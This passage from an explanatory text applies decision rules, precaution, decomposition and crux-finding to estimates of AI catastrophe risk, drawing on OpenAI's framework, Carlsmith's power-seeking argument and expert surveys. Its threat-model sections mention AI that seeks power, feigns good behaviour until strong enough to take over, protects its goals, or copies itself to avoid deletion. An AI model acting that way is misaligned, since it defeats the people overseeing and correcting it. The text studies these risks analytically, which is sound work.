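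Adding an option that the company has no intention of taking can change this result. Suppose it could also leave the engineers in charge and bet against the software maker's shares, losing £300 million if the software is sound and gaining £300 million if it is faulty. The largest regrets, in £ million, become 1,100 for full control, 340 for standby engineers, 300 for leaving the engineers in charge without betting, and 500 for the bet. The company would now leave the engineers in charge without betting, because that option has the smallest of these regrets.

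A fixed risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. The company might refuse any option with more than a 2% chance of losing over £500 million, then choose the most profitable of the rest. If it lowered the threshold to 0.5%, it would have to reject full AI control even on Ruth's estimate of 1%.

Precaution means protecting against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments may not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Neither Ruth nor Colin can show that the software is sound, so the company keeps engineers on standby. It could dismiss them once someone showed that the software was sound, whereas a company that avoided the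 worst case would leave them in charge for as long as a fault was possible.

| Decision rule | If the chance of a fault is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Full AI control | Standby engineers |
| Worst-case avoidance | Engineers in charge | Engineers in charge |
| Minimax regret | Standby engineers | Standby engineers |
| 2% threshold | Full AI control | Standby engineers |
| Precaution | Standby engineers | Standby engineers |

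Three people who believed the 1% estimate could therefore recommend three different options, while someone who believed 1% and someone who believed 10% could recommend the same one.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Meteorologists use a simple form of the expected-value rule for decisions such as whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. A precaution costs C whatever happens, and it prevents a loss of L if the harm would otherwise have occurred. If the probability of the harm is p, the precaution saves p × L on average. It is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

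p > C/L.

The standby engineers cost £40 million and would prevent an £800 million loss if a fault occurred, so they are worth hiring if the chance of a fault is above 5%. Ruth puts the chance at 1% and Colin puts it at 10%, so only Colin would hire them. If the engineers cost £4 million, the threshold would be 0.5% and both analysts would hire them. If they cost £120 million, the threshold would be 15% and neither would.

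The same applies to the 0.12% and 20% chances of existential catastrophe that the two groups gave in 2023. The dispute changes the choice only if the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents is between 0.12% and 20%. Suppose everyone values the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The sceptic would pay up to $120 billion to remove the risk completely, and the concerned person up to $20 trillion. A more realistic precaution might remove only a tenth of the risk, which lowers the limits to $12 billion and $2 trillion. Both people would then support a $10 billion research programme that worked this well, but only the concerned person would support an equally effective pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion.

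Many people would say that $100 trillion is far too low a value for the end of humanity. If the sceptic valued the loss a hundred times higher, perhaps because she counted future generations, her limit would rise from $12 billion to $1.2 trillion and she would support the pause too. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the pause because they value the loss differently.

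The sceptic who wanted the same policy for a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying was right about any precaution that costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent, according to the cost-loss rule. That probably includes safety testing and research, which cost little compared with the loss of nearly five billion lives. But a precaution that costs 10% of the loss, as a very long ban on advanced AI might, would be justified at 25% and not at 1%. The sceptic argued that both probabilities were far above an acceptable threshold. A threshold can be used to decide whether a government should act, but not how much it should spend, and a government that believed the chance was 25% could justify spending 25 times as much as one that believed it was 1%.

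### Inductive risk

Some philosophers think an analyst can't supply a probability and leave the values entirely to somebody else. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was not defective. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

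The required confidence can be calculated in the same way as the value of a precaution. If wrongly calling a drug safe does a harm of *a*, and wrongly calling it dangerous does a harm of *b*, a scientist who wants to minimise expected harm should call it safe only when her credence that it is safe exceeds

a / (a + b).

If both mistakes are equally bad, she needs 50%. If wrongly calling it safe is 99 times as bad, she needs 99%.

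Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the choice to whoever has to act. In his example, a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. The doctor needs more confidence than the vet, so a scientist could serve both by reporting a 98% probability that the batch is safe, but not by declaring it safe.

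Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 98% has accepted the hypothesis that 98% is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was sufficient. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about it. He seems right, since a person can be 98% confident without first forming a view about her own confidence.

Heather Douglas made a stronger objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report, and an error in any of them can affect other people. Her main case was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour makes regulators less likely to miss a dangerous chemical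 but more likely to restrict a harmless one. The doctor and the vet can't undo that choice once the scientist has reported a probability.

Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could ask the scientist to report a result for each way of classifying the slides, as METR did when it published three time horizons for one model. This works when one or two choices matter, but a study may involve hundreds, and the scientist then has to judge which are important enough to report.

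### Burden of proof as a written rule

AI companies face the problem of inductive risk when they decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company should make this decision for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

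OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group uses test results to make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI regards any one round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, but its section on these judgments gives no probability at which the group should treat a threshold as crossed. Suppose the group thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed one. Two companies could share that estimate and still act differently because they disagree about the burden of proof. A company that added safeguards only when it was 95% sure they were needed would release the model without them, while a company that left them out only when it was 95% sure they were unnecessary would add them.

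OpenAI has several times assumed that a model is above the threshold unless shown otherwise. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It later gave the same reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious requests to experts. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the decision as an example for other developers.

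The laboratory trial with novices, which ran that same summer, was inconclusive. A company could have cited it as a reason to leave the safeguards out if it demanded proof of danger, or to keep them if it demanded proof of safety.

In February 2026 the company extended this approach to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in that field. It again lacked definitive evidence, but it could not rule out that the model was capable enough. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It continued some work on Astra but paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

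"Cannot rule out" is compatible with a credence of 5% or 90%. It means that the plausibility of Critical capability was not negligible, but gives little indication of how likely OpenAI thought it was. By 1 September the company had more evidence. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in browser software. In another, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The later finding supports the August decision, but it is a single case, and OpenAI made both judgments itself.

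The precautions had drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including cyberdefense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the precautionary principle gives no guidance when precautions also carry risks. A hospital that can't use Astra to find flaws in its network may be easier to attack. The cost-loss rule can include the harm to the hospital in C, but someone has to estimate that harm first.

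Under OpenAI's rule, a Critical designation does not mean that a model is too dangerous to release. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released another Critical model to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's framework demands, allows and discourages, and concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that it guarantees no particular protection. Two provisions support this conclusion. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, and the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully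 increase the overall risk. OpenAI nevertheless delayed Astra, so a rule can influence what a company does without guaranteeing protection.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all AI developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive cost of that pause as a reason for common standards. In the cost-loss rule, C for a company that pauses alone includes both the cost of the delay and the loss of customers to rivals. If every company pauses, C is lower for each, so a precaution that was not worthwhile before may become so even if no one changes their estimate of the risk.

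L also depends on who is deciding. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who slows down bears the cost directly, while most of the safety benefit goes to society. The developer and the public can therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether the precaution is worth taking.

### Factual and moral disagreement among 272 experts

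Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, once with new countermeasures and once without. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

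The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks the experts considered most severe.

| Risk | No new countermeasures | Pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

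With countermeasures, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These probabilities can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people worried about AI are more likely to volunteer. The researchers also did not choose the experts for their forecasting record.

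Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. But they write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for governing risk, and they conclude that society needs to do much more. This conclusion relies on a decision rule as well as on the experts' beliefs. Elsewhere they cite an international standard, ISO 31000, that recommends ranking risks by probability multiplied by impact, which is closer to expected value.

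To apply the cost-loss rule, a government would also need to know what the countermeasures cost, which the study did not cover. The experts thought countermeasures would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. For a catastrophe that did $100 billion in damage, the minimum to count as one, that reduction would justify spending up to about $10 billion. The experts may have imagined different countermeasures, though, because the study described them only briefly.

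The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed more about extreme cases than about moderate ones. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Among the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

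Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They regard disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning it concerns what people ought to do. For example, experts who disagree about whether a cloud company is responsible for harm that its customers' AI agents cause may agree on every fact but differ about how much blame belongs to a company so far removed from the harm.

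The distinction is useful, but the ratings don't fully separate the two kinds of disagreement. The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked experts for a single score. Only obligation is clearly a moral question. One expert might give the cloud company a low score because she thinks it can't detect what its customers' agents are doing, and another because he thinks the customers should answer for their own agents. Evidence that the company could detect the harm might give only the first expert a reason to change her score.

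## Splitting an estimate into steps

The single score that experts gave for a cloud company's responsibility combined several judgments, and a single probability of catastrophe does the same. Decomposition means splitting such an estimate into several conditional estimates that combine to give it. If a catastrophe requires three things to happen, its probability is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

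Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Ruth's 1% estimate for the power grid multiplied a 10% chance of a serious fault by a 10% chance of a failed takeover given that fault.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, which is broader than the definition in the 2023 study. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

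1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
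4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%.

The report gives reasons for each number. Carlsmith was unsure about incentives mainly because collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or thinks strategically, might do most of the useful work. On alignment difficulty, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, but he also thought competition might lead some developers to release systems they knew to be risky. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control, so he gave disempowerment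 only a 40% chance.

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he entered low but defensible values for every premise, the total fell to about 1%, and with high values it rose to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

### Finding the step behind a gap

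Suppose expert A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and expert B puts it at 0.2%. Both split their estimates into the same three steps.

| Step | Expert A | Expert B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a highly capable system | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The system seeks power | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| People fail to stop it | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| All three | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |

The three ratios multiply to give the hundredfold gap, and the largest is for whether the system would seek power. If B accepted A's figure for that step, her estimate would rise from 0.2% to 2%. If she instead accepted his figure for whether anyone will build the system, it would rise only to 0.4%. So even if they settled their disagreement about how fast AI is progressing, their estimates would still differ by a factor of fifty. They would do better to look in the step about power for a crux, a question whose answer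 would change one person's view.

The comparison works only if both experts mean the same thing by each step. B's 5%, for example, has to be the chance that a highly capable system seeks power, not the chance that a present-day chatbot does.

Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review Carlsmith's argument, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Ten of them gave separate figures for at least the first five premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. They first answered alone, then questioned one another online and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reports their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

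| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Their figures differ by a factor of 400 for alignment difficulty, 80 for disempowerment, and only about 7 for the other four premises combined. One source of this disagreement is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find power useful for achieving them. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that the leading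 defences of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument about existential risk. If he is right, people who relied on those defences should lower their figures. But to go as low as 0.1%, they would also need a positive reason to think that unintended power-seeking will be easy to avoid.

One unusual reviewer can make a step look more disputed than it is. Without Thorstad's estimates, the highest figure for alignment difficulty is about five times the lowest, compared with nine times for timelines.

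Splitting an estimate into steps can also reveal disagreement between people whose totals match. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought high-impact failures were 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% for feasibility and 10% for such failures, expecting people to learn from smaller accidents first. If someone built such a system next year, Wallace would have to raise his estimate a lot, while the engineer would hardly have to raise theirs.

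The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving a 42% chance that all three were true, compared with his 21%. Their total is lower only because of the later premises, especially disempowerment, where his figure is eight times theirs. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, so a good forecasting record is a weak reason to defer to them on it.

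### When multiplication gives too low an answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the main error in this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy". His best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. That result alone can't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who had survived five stages would have been a strong favourite to survive the sixth, so 50% was probably too low for the later stages.

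The size of this error can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose six safeguards stand between AI and a catastrophe, and you think it equally likely that society is competent or incompetent at managing AI. If it is competent, each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and if it is incompetent, each has a 90% chance. Before you learn anything more, the chance that any particular safeguard fails is 50%. Multiplying 50% by itself six times gives 1.6%. But the failure of one safeguard is evidence of incompetence, which raises the chance that the next will fail to 82%, and by the sixth the chance is about 90%. The correct probability that all six fail is

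0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

which is 17 times as high. Someone who treated the steps as independent would have made the same mistake as an engineer who forgot that a fire can stop both pumps.

A long list of steps also lowers the final estimate when people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If ten steps are all certain to happen but you never go above 90% for any of them, you will put their combined probability at 35% at most.

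A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith accepts this limitation. He treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add one or two percentage points for such cases.

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk is at least 5%, but thinks that number is much too low. He used only three steps and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In his view, survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If it required six successes, each with a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be under 5%. A person who finds it hard to give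 high probabilities will therefore estimate a low risk when listing the steps to catastrophe and a high risk when listing the steps to safety.

Carlsmith replies that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do depend on many conditions, and a bias in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, while a version about avoiding catastrophe gave about 95%. He admitted that this was only a modest check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem.

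There is some evidence that splitting an estimate into steps biases it downward. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve reviewers, gave figures that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they put the total at 1%. Part of that gap may be statistical, because multiplying the median for each step does not generally give the median of everyone's totals. However, the people who answered a survey for Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave overall estimates close to the products of their steps. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their own product differed from the estimate they would have given directly. This question is worth adding to any decomposition, because a large difference means the person neglected a condition, left out a route or misjudged the total.

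### A range for every step

Bates argued in 2022 that analysts who multiply their best estimates tend to get answers that are too high, because they ignore how uncertain each estimate is. He asked 42 readers of online forums on AI and related subjects for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed AGI would be invented. Multiplying the survey's central answers gave an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied those answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times.

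The median result was a little under 3%. The mean was higher, at 9.65%, because about one result in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down sharply.

The results are lopsided because a high probability in one step can't offset a low probability in another. Five steps at 60% each multiply to 7.8%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 2.2%.

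Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% for each. If you pick one of their answers at random for each step and multiply the two, the four equally likely results are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9% and their mean is 25%. The main objection is that two of these results combine the optimist's answer for one step with the pessimist's answer for the other, a view neither person holds. If you keep each person's answers together, only 1% and 81% remain, and their mean is 41%.

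Readers of the essay objected that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others for the same reasons. Bates checked this by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. In another check, he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and his headline figure rose to about 7%. The results were still lopsided, but the 1.6% figure depended heavily on a few very low answers and on the assumption of independence.

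The other dispute was about which average should guide action. If you think there is an even chance that the risk is 1% or 81%, your credence in a catastrophe is 41%, and you should use that figure to maximise expected value. Using the median or the geometric mean instead would lead you to refuse precautions that are worth taking on average. The relevant figure from Bates's survey is therefore the mean, which is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate.

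Bates, who preferred the full distribution to any average, replied with an example. An estate agent tells you that your new house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% for houses wired by Smith and 1% for all others. You would find out who wired yours before spending money on anything else. This is a good argument for studying the step that best separates safe worlds from dangerous ones, which in his survey was mainly whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. It doesn't justify 1.6% as a summary. The analogy is also imperfect, because a homeowner can look up the electrician, but nobody yet knows how to settle the differences of opinion that produced the spread in the survey.

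### Fault trees

A chain has only one route to disaster, but a fault tree can have several. Engineers put the disaster at the top and work down through its causes, which they join with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that every cause below it has to occur, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities. An OR gate means that any one is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

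1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Ruth's route to a blackout requires both a fault and then a failed takeover, so it is an AND gate, and its probability is 1%. Suppose she adds hacking as a separate route with a probability of 2%. An OR gate joins the two routes, and the total probability of a blackout is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used a fault tree to compare Nick Bostrom with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. All of the gates in their tree are AND gates, so it works as a chain of six steps and is open to the same objections as Carlsmith's. They set three of the steps to 100% because the two men did not disagree about them in the writings they compared. The other three were in dispute:

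- **Containment fails.** Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that an AI with bad values would give itself away before it had learned to lie convincingly.
- **Humans fail to give the AI safe goals.** Bostrom argues that human values are much harder to build into a machine than a simple goal such as calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel considers them harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so.
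- **The AI fails to give itself safe goals.** Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which might be acceptable to humans.

| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 10% |
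| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 90% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | 5.1 | |

Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves to represent the two positions, and said many of them could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They weighted Bostrom's view of each step by how plausible they found it, and gave the remaining weight to Goertzel's. With these weights, the risk comes to 25%. They thought this was probably too high, partly because they had set three steps to 100%.

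The model gives 26% with equal weights on every step, while averaging the two men's totals of 51% and 10% would give 31%. As in Bates's simulation, the difference arises because weighting each step separately assumes that knowing who is right about one step tells you nothing about who is right about the next.

The model also helps to explain a practical disagreement. Bostrom has favoured isolating an advanced AI project from the outside world, while Goertzel argues that an AI would be safer if it interacted with many people. Isolation makes containment less likely to fail, but it could prevent the AI from learning human values. Suppose isolation halves the chance that containment fails. On Bostrom's numbers, humans have a 90% chance of failing to give the AI safe goals. Isolation can raise that only to 100%, so the total risk must fall by at least 44%. On Goertzel's numbers, the chance of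 failing to give the AI safe goals is 40%. If isolation raised it to 90%, the total risk would rise by an eighth. These figures don't predict what isolation would really do, but they show that the two sides would need to measure how much it changes the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a better subject for decomposition than superintelligence because it has already happened many times. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published nine models of different attacks, following the approach that Touzet and colleagues had proposed. Each model estimates the expected damage per year from four factors:

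number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

As a hypothetical example, if 100 criminal groups each made 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the damage would be about five times as high, although no single change would look dramatic.

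The researchers split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first used records of past attacks and other intelligence to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and had a specialist review the result. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and gave a range around each estimate. For the other eight, the researchers used language models in the role of experts. They then combined the ranges in a simulation.

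In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The expected damage rose significantly further with a system that could reliably solve every task in the tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

Some of the human experts were far more confident in their estimates than others. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% but a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder, so the models are least reliable for the most capable AI systems. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they were more certain and often predicted much smaller increases in quantities. Since eight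 of the nine models depend on simulated experts, their results may understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions yet. They published the figures partly so that other experts could say which ones they disagree with.

### Safety cases and missing branches

Decomposition doesn't require numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use: that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted even without them, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

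A critic can challenge one claim in a safety case without assigning it a probability. But small doubts about each claim still add up, even when nobody states them as numbers. If a case needs ten claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the whole case has only about a 60% chance of being sound. A reader who sees ten claims marked "well supported" may not notice how uncertain the whole case is.

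People who write a safety case can also start by assuming its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the beginning that the Nimrod was safe and had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

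Allowing for the chance that a whole argument is flawed gives some protection against omissions like this, but it doesn't identify them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to look for them. One group writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might prevent it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers combine the results. The paper recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. A writer who also had to estimate the probability might drop a story as too far-fetched before anyone else had considered it.

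Detailed stories can distort the underwriters' estimates. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. To guard against this, an underwriter could first estimate the chance of any successful attack on a power grid, and only then estimate what share of that chance comes from the scenario she has just read.

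## Finding the questions on which a dispute turns

Experts A and B put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.2%. They disagreed most about whether a highly capable AI system would seek power, so they can look there for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Nobody can settle this year whether a future system would seek power, so A and B need a narrower question, such as whether a model in a realistic test will copy itself to another computer to avoid deletion.

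A double crux is a crux for both sides. For Ruth and Colin, it is whether the engineers could take back manual control of the grid in time. If a drill showed that they usually could, Colin would lower his estimate from 10% to about 1%. If it showed that they never could, Ruth would raise hers from 1% to 10%. Suppose Ruth also trusts the software maker's engineers and would be alarmed if several of them resigned in protest, while Colin gives their opinion no weight. The resignations would then be a crux only for Ruth, and arguing about them would not change Colin's estimate.

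The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, popularised a method for finding double cruxes. Two people list their own cruxes, look for one they share, and discuss that instead of the original claim.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the cruxes of the dispute over AI risk and to measure how good each one was. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) gives the full results, and *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in December 2025.

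The institute chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in its earlier tournament. It also chose eleven concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The participants worked from 1 April to 31 May. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' extra work included reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

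Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour, nearly all of them about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of the risk would have to be if the answer was no.

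The table shows the participants' estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
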